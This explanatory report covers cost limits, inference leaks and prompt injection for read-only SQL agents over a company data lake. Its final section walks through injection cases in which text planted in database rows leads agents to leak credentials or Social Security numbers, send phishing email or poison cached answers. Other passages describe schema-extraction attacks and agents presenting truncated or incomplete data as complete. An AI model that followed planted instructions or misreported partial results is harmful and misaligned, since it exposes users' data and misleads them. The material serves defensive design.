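BigQuery has daily quotas for each project (Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources and billing) and for each user within a project. According to Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas*, the default is 200 TiB a day for a project, which would cost $1,250, and no limit for a user. These quotas can stop a query before it runs, so a project with a 10 TB quota can't run an 11 TB query.

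According to Google Cloud's *Controlling your BigQuery costs*, a company can't set the user quota for one particular user or service account, only for everyone in the project. An agent with its own account therefore gets the same quota as a human analyst. With user pass-through, the agent's queries presumably count toward the analyst's quota, so a wasteful agent could leave analysts unable to run their own queries.

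When a project reaches its quota, BigQuery stops working for everyone in it until midnight Pacific Time. If the retailer's agent shared a project with the company's dashboards, a loop in the agent could stop the dashboards from working. Giving the agent its own project prevents this and makes the project quota a limit on the agent alone. But Google Cloud notes that a user who reaches a quota can run the query from another project that has access to the data, so the agent's account should not have permission to run queries in any other project.

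An older version of Google Cloud's quota page describes the quotas as approximate, so it's sensible to set them somewhat below what the company can afford. The quotas apply only when the company pays by the byte. Google Cloud's billing budgets are a separate feature that sends email alerts as spending rises but does not stop queries.

Athena's limit for a whole workgroup also sends an alert but doesn't stop queries. An administrator can connect the alert to a small program that disables the workgroup, which would block new queries. Without that step, an agent stuck in a loop could keep running queries until someone reads the alert.

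Trino can limit how many bytes a group or a single user scans in each period. The sample configuration in Trino's *Resource groups* lets most users run one query at a time and scan 10 GB an hour. Once a user reaches the limit, Trino makes new queries wait, but it doesn't stop a query that has already started. At the retailer, an analyst could run the 3.58 GiB sales query three times in an hour, slightly exceeding the limit, and a fourth run would have to wait. A single query that scans the whole table could also start and far exceed the limit, so the limit is only effective when combined with a cap on each query.

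In Snowflake, a company can give its agents a separate virtual warehouse and attach a resource monitor, which suspends the warehouse when it has used a set number of credits. Smaller warehouses use fewer credits per hour, so choosing a small one also limits how fast an agent can spend.

An engine cannot group queries by question unless the tool server tracks which ones belong together. If the tool server adds up the bytes for each conversation, it can stop a runaway task before it uses a whole day's budget. It can also count spending on the model, which may be the larger part of the bill.

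### How much agents spend under a per-query cap

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents spend when they have a cap on each query but no total budget. The researchers, from the company TextQL, simulated a year of business at a New York food delivery company. The simulated company's data warehouse has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, and takes up 941 GB in BigQuery. Agents had to complete 210 tasks, such as forecasting courier pay and finding fraudulent accounts.

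Each query could scan at most 20 GiB, but there was no limit on the number of queries. A run ended after 500 model calls or four hours. The agents' instructions and tool descriptions did not include the price of a query or the 20 GiB limit, so the agents had little reason to economize.

The 9,869 graded runs scanned 986 TiB, which costs $6,160 at list price. The models cost $14,502, so queries made up about 30% of the total. An average run scanned about 100 GiB, and its queries cost 62 cents.

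Tomitsuka and colleagues found that a minority of runs repeatedly scanned close to the 20 GiB per-query cap, which pulled every model's average query cost per task well above its median. For Claude Opus 5.5, the median was 27 cents and the average was 82 cents. The most expensive run, by Muse Spark 1.3, cost $11.36, which corresponds to scanning about 1.8 TiB, or roughly twice the size of the whole warehouse. Scanning that much under the cap took at least 94 queries.

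A total budget could therefore be set at several times the cost of a typical task and still stop the most expensive runs. The 500-call limit would have been a poor substitute because only 56 runs reached it.

### Cheap models and expensive queries

The table shows results for six of the 14 models. A task counts as solved if it scored at least 95 out of 100, and as failed if it scored below 5. The last column shows each model's total spending, including queries, divided by the number of tasks it solved.

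| Model | Tasks solved | Model cost per task | Query cost per task | Share of query cost on failed tasks | Total cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | $4.71 | $0.82 | 9% | $16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | $2.71 | $0.61 | 15% | $12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | $0.49 | $0.60 | 22% | $4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.6% | $0.42 | $1.31 | 47% | $10 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 13.8% | $4.89 | $1.63 | 57% | $47 |
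| GPT-6 Luna | 7.6% | $0.06 | $0.65 | 69% | $9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 costs almost 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna for the model alone, but about eight times as much with queries included, because queries make up 92% of Luna's total cost. Luna also solved far fewer tasks, so its total cost per solved task was more than half that of Opus. It was also about twice that of GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the lowest cost per solved task of all 14 models.

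Weaker models spent a larger share of their query budget on failed tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest query cost, at 25 cents per task, but 84% of its query spending went to tasks it failed. Many small queries can also be wasteful. Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 41% of its query budget on failed tasks, even though most of its queries were about 0.7 GB, far below the cap.

These costs may not carry over to a real company. The simulated warehouse is tidier than most, and each model attempted each task only once at a given setting. Tomitsuka and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to compare agents, not to predict how they would perform on a company's own data. A model that solves few tasks probably solves the easier ones, which makes its cost per solved task look lower than it should.

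Eizaguirre and colleagues also found large differences in cost on small tables among the ten models they tested in February 2026. On eight fairly easy questions, the expected cost of a valid result ranged from 0.44 cents for Gemini 3 Flash to 3.9 cents for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the cost and time comes from the model when the data is small, but from the query once the data is large enough.

They also treat extra columns differently from other mistakes, counting the result as valid but giving it a lower score. A user can ignore an unwanted column at no cost, whereas correcting the query means paying for another scan. If the question needs two columns and the query returns 20, the result gets a tenth of the credit. The tool server could likewise accept an answer with extra columns once the scan has run. Catching them beforehand is still better, since selecting all 20 columns makes the retailer's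 weekly query ten times as expensive.

### When a limit is too low

A strict cap can cost more than it saves. Under the retailer's 20 GiB cap, a query that reads two columns can cover 39 days of orders. If the analyst asks for last quarter's sales, BigQuery rejects a query that would have cost 28 cents. BigQuery doesn't charge for the rejected query, but the agent then has to call the model again to find another way. In *Argo-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 6 cents per call on average, so five extra calls would cost about as much as the rejected query.

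The agent can get around the cap by splitting the quarter into three monthly queries that each read about 15 GiB. This gives the right total and costs the same 28 cents, but it doesn't work for every calculation. For example, the agent can't calculate the quarter's median order value from three monthly medians. A model that combines the monthly medians anyway will return a plausible but wrong number.

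The agent could also shorten the period until the query fits the limit, then present five weeks of sales as the full quarter's. A row cap can cause a similar error if the model sees only 50 of 3,000 rows and adds those up as the total. The tool server should therefore report how many rows it left out.

*Argo-Bench* describes a related failure caused by missing records rather than a limit. One task asked how many location reports a courier app had sent each month, but the warehouse kept only some of them. Of 47 runs, 46 got every month wrong, and 29 gave the number of stored reports for January, which was about 7% too low. GPT-6 Astra found the gap and wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. An agent might do the same with data cut short by a cap, so the tool server should attach a warning that the analyst sees even if the model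 leaves it out of the answer.

It also helps if the error message includes both the limit and the number of bytes the query would need, as BigQuery's does, so that the model can decide whether to drop a column or shorten the period. The tool server could also show the analyst the price and offer to run the query once with a higher cap. Most analysts would approve 28 cents and question $31.25. The approval has to come from the analyst through the tool server, and the model must not be able to grant it. The retailer should also consider that cost figures can give hints about hidden rows.

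Read-only access makes it harder to cut query costs by saving intermediate results. Google Cloud recommends splitting a large analysis into stages and saving each result as a table, so that later queries read the small table instead of the large one. An agent that can't create tables has to scan the original every time. In *Argo-Bench*, the tool server saved each result of up to a million rows as a file that the agent could analyze in Python without another scan. These files need the same protection as Athena's result files.

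The retailer's administrator could also maintain a summary table with one row per store per day. With 200 stores and 1,000 days, the table would have 200,000 rows, and a question about any quarter would cost a fraction of a cent. The row rules on `orders` would have to apply to this table too.

For most companies, a generous cap on each query with a firm daily budget seems better than a tight cap with no budget. The retailer might allow 200 GiB per query, which costs $1.22 and is enough for two columns over a full year. A quota of 2 TiB a day for the agent's project would limit spending on queries to about $12.50 a day and still allow more than 500 queries like the one for last week's sales. If analysts regularly reach the quota before the end of the day, the retailer can check the query log to see whether the agent is scanning more data than it needs or the quota is too small.

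## How can permitted queries reveal what they never return?

Suppose the retailer wants its analysts to compare towns across the whole company. The northern analyst may not see individual southern customers, so the agent returns only totals for groups of at least five of them. The analyst asks what customers in one small southern town spent last year, and the agent returns $5,000 for the town's ten customers. The analyst then asks for the same total without business accounts. The town has only one, so the agent returns $4,200 for the other nine customers. Both queries meet the minimum group size, but the difference between the totals shows that the business spent $800.

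This is an inference leak, in which a user learns a protected value from answers that never state it. Grants, row rules and masks control what each query may read or return, and both of these queries returned only what the retailer allows. The risk arises wherever a user is allowed to see statistics about people but not their records. The northern analyst can already open northern customers' records, so subtracting one northern total from another would reveal nothing new.

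### Why a minimum group size isn't enough

This problem predates language models. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) studies databases that block queries about any group smaller than some number $k$. Such a database must also block queries about groups larger than $n-k$, where $n$ is the number of people in it. Otherwise a user could subtract the total for nearly everyone from the total for everyone and learn about the few left out.

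Subtraction still works even with both limits. The calculation for the southern town uses what Denning and colleagues call an individual tracker. It depends on knowing something that singles out one person, such as having the town's only business account, and each new target requires a new tracker. Their main result concerns a general tracker, a single group that helps to isolate anyone in the database. Any group with between $2k$ and $n-2k$ members can serve as one.

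Let $T$ be the tracker, $C$ the person of interest and $q$ the total for a group. The database won't report on $C$ alone, so the user asks about two larger groups, "$C$ or $T$" and "$C$ or not $T$". Together these include everybody once and $C$ twice. Subtracting the total for everybody leaves $C$:

$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - \big(q(T) + q(\text{not } T)\big)$$

Denning and colleagues give an example with 12 university employees, in which the database answers only queries about groups of two to ten people. Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor, and the seven men serve as the tracker. The men earn $104,000 in total and the women $90,000, which makes $194,000 for everybody. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000. The total for the women and Dodd is still $90,000, because she is already one of the women. Dodd's salary is therefore $119,000 +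 $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. Subtracting the men's total from $119,000 would give the same answer here, but the longer formula also works when the target group $C$ is a small group of both men and women.

A general tracker is guaranteed to exist if the database has at least $4k$ people and they fall into at least $2k+1$ distinguishable groups. With a minimum of $k = 5$, that means 20 people in 11 groups, so a retailer with at least 20 customers spread across 11 stores qualifies. Raising the minimum doesn't help much. A general tracker can exist until the minimum exceeds a quarter of the database, and a more complicated version that uses two groups can work up to a third. With a minimum that high, the database would refuse most useful questions.

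Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite calculations by Jan Schlörer showing that, if every value in a category is equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so a guess would usually succeed. The result is a mathematical proof, so it doesn't depend on a flaw in any particular product, but it does assume exact answers and data that stays the same between queries.

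### What an agent adds

A general tracker needs at most six queries to isolate a person or small group. OpenAI's o3 ran about twice that many per task in tests by Liu and colleagues, so the number of queries would not look unusual in a log.

An agent can also do this by accident. Analysts often ask for a total without an outlier, and an agent that checks its own work may remove one without being asked. The totals with and without the outlier are then both in the model's context. If the analyst asks how much difference the business account made, the model can subtract one total from the other without running a query that the engine could check.

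*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys privacy research on agents that work with data. It finds that the least protected risks are inference over a session and compositional leakage, in which answers that are each within policy reveal something when combined. The study it cites as measuring compositional leakage tested several agents exchanging messages, so it doesn't show how often a SQL agent exposes someone by subtracting one total from another. None of the benchmarks the survey reviews tests an agent across databases, documents, memory and other agents under one privacy policy.

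Of the protections they compare, only information-flow control covers both risks. It labels each piece of data and restricts where that data, and anything computed from it, may go. This could stop an agent from emailing a total to an outsider, but it seems less useful against the northern analyst, who is allowed to see both town totals and can do the subtraction on paper.

Changes in the data can also reveal individual records. If one customer places an order between two runs of the same query, the totals differ by the amount of that order. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), thought that a company could probably ignore this risk if users couldn't update the database themselves. A read-only agent can't make updates, but a modern lake makes the comparison easier than it was in 1983. Iceberg keeps older versions of a table for a while, so an agent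 may be able to request yesterday's total and today's in the same minute.

### Filtering and joining on a masked column

A mask hides a column's values, but in some engines a query can still use the real values to choose rows. Microsoft's *Dynamic data masking* shows this for Fabric, the company's data platform. The salary column is masked, so every salary appears as zero. A query for employees who earn within a dollar of $100,000 still returns two names, so whoever runs it learns almost exactly what those two people earn.

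Someone can find an unknown salary by repeatedly asking whether it is above or below some figure, halving the possible range each time. Twenty such questions are enough for any whole-dollar salary up to about $1 million. Ordinary questions can also leak salary information. If a manager asks who earns more than $100,000, the agent will naturally filter on salary and return a list of names, which reveals that each person on it earns more than that amount. Microsoft says masking helps prevent accidental exposure but doesn't stop a user determined to infer the values.

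Other engines apply the mask earlier. According to Snowflake's *Understanding Dynamic Data Masking*, the engine masks a column everywhere it appears in a query, including in filters. AWS's *Considerations when using dynamic data masking* describes a similar order for Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, with masks applied before filters. A search for a particular salary then compares it with the masked values and finds nothing. This is much safer, but the agent may report that nobody earns $100,000 unless the tool server has notified it of the mask.

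If masking turned every email address into the same text, the retailer couldn't use the column to match customers across two tables. BigQuery can instead replace each address with a hash, a code computed from the address that is always the same for the same address. Google Cloud's *Introduction to data masking* recommends this for columns that users need to join on. Hashing hides the addresses from casual view, but BigQuery uses SHA-256, a public formula. Someone with a list of likely addresses could therefore compute their hashes, check which ones appear in the table, and learn which of those people are customers.

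Row rules can also reveal masked values. In BigQuery, a row rule can filter rows on the real value of a column that the user sees only in masked form. Google Cloud's *Introduction to BigQuery row-level security* gives the example of a user who may see only rows from the United States, with the location column masked. A user who knows the rule can infer that the masked location in every row they see is the United States.

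If an engine masks a sensitive column only in its results, the retailer should deny the agent all access to that column, so that the engine rejects even queries that filter on it.

### Errors, query plans and statistics

Row rules can fail if the engine processes a hidden row before it applies the rule. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* demonstrates this with a view that is supposed to leave out certain phone numbers. If a function in the user's query takes little compute, PostgreSQL may run it before the view's own filter, so the function receives the hidden numbers too. A user who can't create functions may still be able to use a built-in one. Many functions that convert data between types include the original value in their error messages, so a failed conversion can print a hidden value.

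The retailer could have this problem if it gave the agent a PostgreSQL view of northern customers and assumed that the view's filter always ran first. A setting called a security barrier makes PostgreSQL apply the filter before any function that might leak data. Row-level security on a table already works this way. The protection can make queries much slower because PostgreSQL can't use some faster ways of running them.

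The tool server should also limit what error messages reveal. A message needs to identify a misspelled column, but it doesn't need to include the value that caused a conversion to fail. The server can pass on the error type and column name and remove any data.

A query plan, the engine's description of how it will run a query, can also give hints about hidden data. PostgreSQL can run the query and add statistics about the run to the plan. The proposal in the developers' discussion *Restrict EXPLAIN (ANALYZE) for RLS and security_barrier views* notes that these statistics can include how many rows a filter removed. If a query about one southern customer returns nothing but the plan reports one removed row, that customer exists. The proposal describes this as far more conclusive than query timing. An agent that answers sales questions doesn't need these statistics, so the tool server should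 block the command that produces them.

PostgreSQL also had a flaw of this kind until August 2025. To plan queries, it samples each column and stores details such as the most common values. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713* (2025) explains that a user could create a comparison operator that received these samples, including values from rows that a row rule was supposed to hide. Two earlier fixes, for flaws with 2017 and 2019 CVE numbers, had not fully closed this type of leak. PostgreSQL rates the flaw only 3.1 out of 10 for severity, partly because the attack is complicated. An agent whose role couldn't create functions or operators probably couldn't have carried out the attack.

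Because a read-only agent can't add rows, it also can't use duplicate-key errors to detect hidden ones. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, checks for duplicate keys bypass row-level security. Someone who tries to add a customer number and gets a "duplicate" error learns that a hidden row already uses it.

### Timing and bytes billed

Hidden rows can also affect how long a query takes and how much data it reads. Google Cloud's *Best practices for row-level security in BigQuery* warns that a user could infer hidden values by timing many queries over a range of key values. This works on columns that BigQuery uses for partitioning or clustering, because their values determine which data it can skip. Query times vary for other reasons, but repeating the queries averages out much of that variation.

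To limit these leaks, BigQuery hides the number of bytes processed and billed, the number of partitions and the query plan whenever a table has row rules. A user with access to billing records could still watch how the total changes. A query also fails if it would read more than its byte cap, so a user could narrow down the number of bytes by trying different caps.

Google Cloud says that these attacks need many queries, and it doesn't report any measured success. They remain mostly theoretical for the retailer, where an attacker might learn roughly how many southern orders came in on a certain day. Still, an agent can easily run thousands of queries, so a daily query budget also has some privacy value. The tool server should set the byte cap itself and keep query times out of the model's context. It should also hide exact byte counts and prices for tables with row rules, even though they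 help an analyst judge an expensive query.

Google Cloud recommends putting hidden rows in a separate table if even their number is secret. The northern agent then has no access to the table with southern data, and its queries take the same time whatever that table contains. Google also advises against using row rules to separate different organizations. PostgreSQL's documentation suggests that a company worried about such channels should probably give the user no access to the data.

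### Table and column names

As with the table of planned layoffs, a name alone can be confidential, and a model that has the full schema may mention it.

Klisura and Rios (2024), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, tested whether a user who can see only a model's replies can reconstruct the schema in its prompt. They sent each model a mixture of random characters and questions about the database. GPT-4 then examined the replies, guessed the schema and wrote 30 more questions to fill in the gaps.

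The table gives their F1 scores, where 1 means the attack recovered every name and invented none. Each cell lists the score for Spider, then BIRD. The protective prompt told the model to refuse questions about the schema and nonsense.

| What the attack recovered | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with protective prompt | Code Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table names | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Columns, matched to the right table | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.50 |
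| Table names, using only random characters | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.96 / 0.89 |

With the protective prompt, GPT-4 leaked almost nothing in response to random characters, but ordinary questions still revealed most table names. That is unsurprising, since a useful answer about orders has to mention the `orders` table. More questions also revealed more columns. When Klisura and Rios increased the starting inputs from 50 to 300, GPT-4's score for columns on BIRD rose from 0.35 to 0.60.

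These models are old, and the databases averaged only five to seven tables. But the 2026 survey suggests that schema leaks still occur. Lahjouji and Colaco attribute them mainly to the queries and error messages that an agent produces in normal use, with no attacker involved.

Klisura and Rios recommend giving the model only the parts of the schema that its user may see. Fei and Yang's results suggest withholding only names that are themselves confidential. If analysts can already browse the full list of tables, hiding it from their agent protects nothing.

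### Refusing some of the queries

A minimum group size is the easiest protection to add. Snowflake's *Aggregation policies* describes a rule that sets the minimum number of records in each group. If a query groups spending by town and some towns have too few records, Snowflake combines them into a remainder group with no town name. If the remainder group also has too few records, its values are blank.

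Suppose a result lists the number of customers in three towns, which have ten, eight and two, but leaves the third count blank. Someone who knows there are 20 customers in total can subtract the two visible counts to get the third. A total can also reveal one member's data even when the group isn't small. If a wholesaler accounts for 95% of the spending in a group of ten, the group's total is a good estimate of the wholesaler's own spending. Denning and Schlorer note that the US Census Bureau had a separate rule that treated a figure as sensitive if a few members made up too much of it.

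A database could also limit how finely a query divides people. If a query groups customers by store, month of birth and account type, many groups will contain only one person. In data from 27 databases, Denning and Schlorer found that the risk of singling someone out was about 1% when groups averaged 17 records. The average is easy to calculate in advance, but some groups may still be too small.

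Restricting overlap addresses subtraction more directly. The database refuses any query whose group shares more than a few people with a group it has already reported on. This would block the second query about the southern town, but also most legitimate work, because every other total overlaps with the company-wide total once the retailer has released it. Denning and Schlorer conclude that the method is of no practical interest.

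Query auditing is more selective, because it refuses only queries whose answers, combined with earlier ones, would reveal one person's value. Denning and Schlorer describe an "audit expert" by Chin and Özsoyoğlu that represents each answered total as a row with one column per person, marked 1 if the total includes that person and 0 if not. The row for the first query about the southern town has ten 1s, and the row for the second has nine. Subtracting one row from the other leaves a single 1, so the auditor refuses the second query.

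Each check takes time proportional to the square of the number of people, or roughly a trillion steps per query for a million customers. The method also misses close estimates and groups of two, and it can refuse a useful query because of an earlier trivial one. Because analysts can share answers, the auditor would have to keep one history for everyone, so one person's questions could block another's.

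A simpler form of auditing is to have someone review the query log for series of queries about nearly identical groups. This doesn't prevent a leak, but it may deter an employee who knows the log is reviewed. An accidental leak would look much the same in the log as a deliberate one.

### Computing the answers in advance

Census agencies often decide which figures to release before anyone asks. They hide small cells in a table, then hide enough others that nobody can recover the small ones by subtraction. In the example with three towns, they would also have to hide the figure for one of the larger towns. The retailer could either do the same or merge small towns with their neighbors, then give the agent access only to the finished table.

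A fixed table of statistics is secure if someone has checked it properly, because the agent can't define new groups. Querying it also takes little computation. But Denning and Schlorer point out that choosing which cells to hide can take a lot of computation when a table has many dimensions, and that new data can make those choices out of date. The agent also can't answer questions that nobody anticipated.

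A summary table can still reveal an individual's data. If a store had only one customer on a given day, that day's row in the retailer's table of daily sales by store shows what the customer spent.

### Adding noise

The company can also make each answer slightly wrong, so that no one can learn anything from small differences between answers. If the error is simply random each time, someone can repeat the question and average the results to cancel it out. Denning and Schlorer suggest always giving the same answer to equivalent queries. This is hard when queries are free-form, and harder with a language model, which may write the same question in SQL several different ways.

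Differential privacy instead limits how much all the answers together can reveal. Let $M$ be a randomized method of answering a question. It satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set $S$ of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, then $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so including any one person's data can make an answer at most 1.65 times as likely.

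For a count, the usual method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. The scale of the noise is $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the result. Adding or removing one customer changes a count of customers by 1, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the scale is 2. The noisy count will be within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time. An error of 6 is serious for a town with ten customers but negligible for a region with 50,000.

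Totals need a limit on each person's contribution. If the retailer counts at most $1,000 of spending per customer, the noise scale at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is $2,000, and 95% of answers fall within about $6,000 of the true total. That noise would make the answer for the southern town useless, because its true total is only $5,000, and would also hide the difference between the two totals, as intended. For 10,000 customers who spend $5 million altogether, the same noise is an error of about 0.12%.

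Each answer uses up some privacy. If two answers have parameters $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the pair satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. A company can therefore set a total budget and refuse further questions once it is gone. With a budget of 5, ten counts at 0.5 each use it up. An agent that runs a dozen queries per task would run out before finishing its first. The retailer could instead divide the budget among more questions and accept less accurate answers:

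| Counts the budget must cover | $\varepsilon$ for each | 95% of answers are within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 600 |

More careful accounting can allow more queries, but the budget will still run out. Without an enforced budget, somebody could ask for the same count 100 times at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and average the answers. Rounded to a whole number, that average would match the true count about 92% of the time. Saving the first noisy answer and reusing it causes no further privacy loss, but the tool server has to recognize when a question is a repeat.

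It's also unclear whether analysts should have separate privacy budgets or share one. Analysts with separate budgets can pool their answers, but if the whole company shares a budget, one agent stuck in a loop can use it up in minutes. Agents also normally explore a table by looking at individual rows, which differential privacy doesn't allow.

Lahjouji and Colaco describe the budget for a whole agent session as an open problem. The arithmetic works for a series of noisy totals, but nobody has a general way to combine it with the agent's other steps, such as reading a document or saving a result to memory.

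### What the lake engines offer

Snowflake and BigQuery have the most built-in protection against this kind of inference. Both can enforce minimum group sizes, answer queries with differential privacy, and track a privacy budget. In Snowflake, the budget refills at an interval that an administrator chooses, which keeps the data usable. But the limit on what queries can reveal applies to each interval separately, so a user can learn more by querying over several intervals.

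Athena has neither control. AWS offers both in Clean Rooms, a separate service for analyzing data shared between companies. Trino has neither built in. Spark users can add differential privacy with open-source libraries, but a library protects only the queries that go through it, so the agent must have no other way to query the table. None of these engines appears to include an automatic auditor like Chin and Özsoyoğlu's.

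For comparing towns, the retailer would probably do best with a precomputed table that covers only finished months and merges the smallest towns. It could then remove the agent's access to southern customer records. Differential privacy makes more sense if the retailer wants many people to ask new questions about a large population and can accept approximate answers. A minimum group size alone is suitable for trusted analysts, because it prevents a careless query from revealing one person's spending but doesn't stop someone from deliberately working it out by subtracting one total from another.

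## Can text stored in the lake turn a read-only agent against its user?

Planted text can cause a leak even when the user is honest, unlike an inference leak, which requires a user to work out a value they aren't supposed to know. Suppose the retailer's customer service manager is allowed to read `support_messages` and every customer's record, and asks an agent with the same access to summarize the week's complaints.

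If an outsider has planted instructions in one of the messages and the model follows them, its next query might fetch the email addresses of the biggest spenders. The manager is allowed to read those addresses, so neither user pass-through nor a read-only role would stop the query, and it would cost too little to reach a spending cap.

At this point the addresses are only in the model's context, so the outsider doesn't have them yet. They leak if the agent then sends them somewhere the outsider can see, such as in an email.

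### Three conditions for a leak

This kind of theft needs private data that the agent can read, text that an attacker controls, and an outbound channel, meaning any way for data the agent has read to reach someone else. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination a "lethal trifecta" in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. If any one is missing, the attacker can't steal data this way.

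The retailer has an agent so that it can query private data. Text from outsiders is hard to exclude because customers write more than support messages. They also type their own names and delivery instructions, so `customers` could contain planted text too. The masks on names and email addresses in the sales agent's view happen to keep such text away from the model. Of the three, outbound channels are often the easiest to remove.

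Willison describes a demonstration by the security company General Analysis in which a single tool server, from the PostgreSQL hosting company Supabase, meets all three conditions. A developer asks Cursor, a coding agent, to list the latest support tickets. The agent's account bypasses row-level security, so the agent can also read a table of credentials for other services. An attacker has planted a ticket with instructions for the agent to copy those credentials into the ticket's conversation as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

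The data leaked here through a write to the database, which a read-only role would have blocked. An account with no access to the credentials table would also have prevented the leak, by keeping the private data out of reach. In both cases the model would still have read the planted ticket. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, but Willison warns of an "enormous risk" even with that mode on and wants the company to say so more plainly.

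The warning makes sense because most such attacks combine several tool servers. A coding agent with read-only access to the database may also be able to post on a website or send a web request. A company therefore has to check all of an agent's tools for outbound channels, including tools that a user adds later.

### What an agent with email can do

*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* shows that an outbound channel can do damage without carrying private data. Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, built a test agent called Pandora that turns questions into SQL, runs the query and has a model summarize the result. In one scenario, a customer service representative asks about a customer's purchases, and the result includes text that an outsider typed into a field such as feedback or delivery instructions. The model then emails the company's staff a fake security notice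 with a link to a malicious site instead of summarizing the result.

Limiting what the agent could read wouldn't have prevented this, because the email contained nothing from the database. The email was dangerous because it came from inside the company.

Park also tested a system that saves answers and reuses them for similar questions. It compares questions by meaning, using lists of numbers called embeddings, so differently worded questions can match. An attacker submits an entry whose title resembles a question users are likely to ask. The system saves the entry, and a model reads the planted text whenever a later question is close enough. A single entry can affect many users over a long period. If the retailer's tool server saved answers about support messages, someone who deleted a planted message from the lake would also have to clear the saved answers.

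### OMNI-LEAK

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks like those Park tested succeed. Their system had three agents: one that ran SQL, one that sent emails, and an orchestrator that took the user's request and passed parts of it to the other two. The database had a public table of employees and a private one with their Social Security numbers. If a user wasn't allowed to see the private table, the SQL agent couldn't read it or tell that it existed.

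These access rules held throughout. The attacker, who never had access to the private table, put text in the public table's department field and waited for someone with more access to ask an ordinary question, such as which department an employee worked in. The SQL agent read the planted text, fetched the Social Security numbers and asked the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one that named the private table and column and one that didn't. They ran every version ten times with each combination of five questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers went to the correct address. The table shows the average number of user requests it took for one attack to succeed. The ranges cover the three database sizes.

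| Model | Attacker knows the table and column names | Attacker doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no successes | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

An appendix gives one of GPT-4.1-mini's figures as 13 instead of 9, but with either number, hiding the schema from the attacker offered little protection. A larger database didn't help either. But all five questions were about departments, the field that held the planted text. In a real lake, most questions wouldn't touch the planted row, so attacks would succeed less often per request.

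The researchers also tried two setups with no email agent. The attacker's text now told the SQL agent to copy the private numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse in these setups, leaking the numbers about once in every 9 to 15 requests when the attacker knew the table and column names. Naik and colleagues suspect that it had learned in training to distrust messages with suspicious email addresses, which these attacks no longer contained. A read-only role would have blocked all of these copies, whatever the model did.

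A strong model can also fail because of a weaker one. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the SQL, attacks succeeded about once in 6 to 16 requests. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instructions, so Claude didn't receive the original wording, which might have helped it detect the attack. A company that uses a cheaper model to read the data therefore can't rely on a better model to catch the attack later.

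### Newer models

All five models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones resist planted instructions better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation their text would enter and knew which action they had to cause, so they had more information than someone filling in the retailer's contact form.

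In most of the scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of it. Participants still succeeded 8,648 times. The customer service manager might therefore get a good summary of complaints from an agent that had also emailed out the customer list.

The next table compares two more recent tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures that Anthropic published for its own and other companies' models. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. Both report how often at least one of several attempts succeeded.

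| Model | Anthropic's figures, 15 attempts | PromptArmor's figures, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not listed | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not listed | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | Not listed | 91.4% |

Claude Opus 5 failed five times as often in PromptArmor's test, with a third as many attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the same model succeeded across 129 web browser scenarios, though the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. Attack success rates therefore depend heavily on the attacks and tasks in the test, and none of these tests used SQL agents. The choice of model clearly matters, but the retailer can't use any figure in the table to predict how often its own agent would fail.

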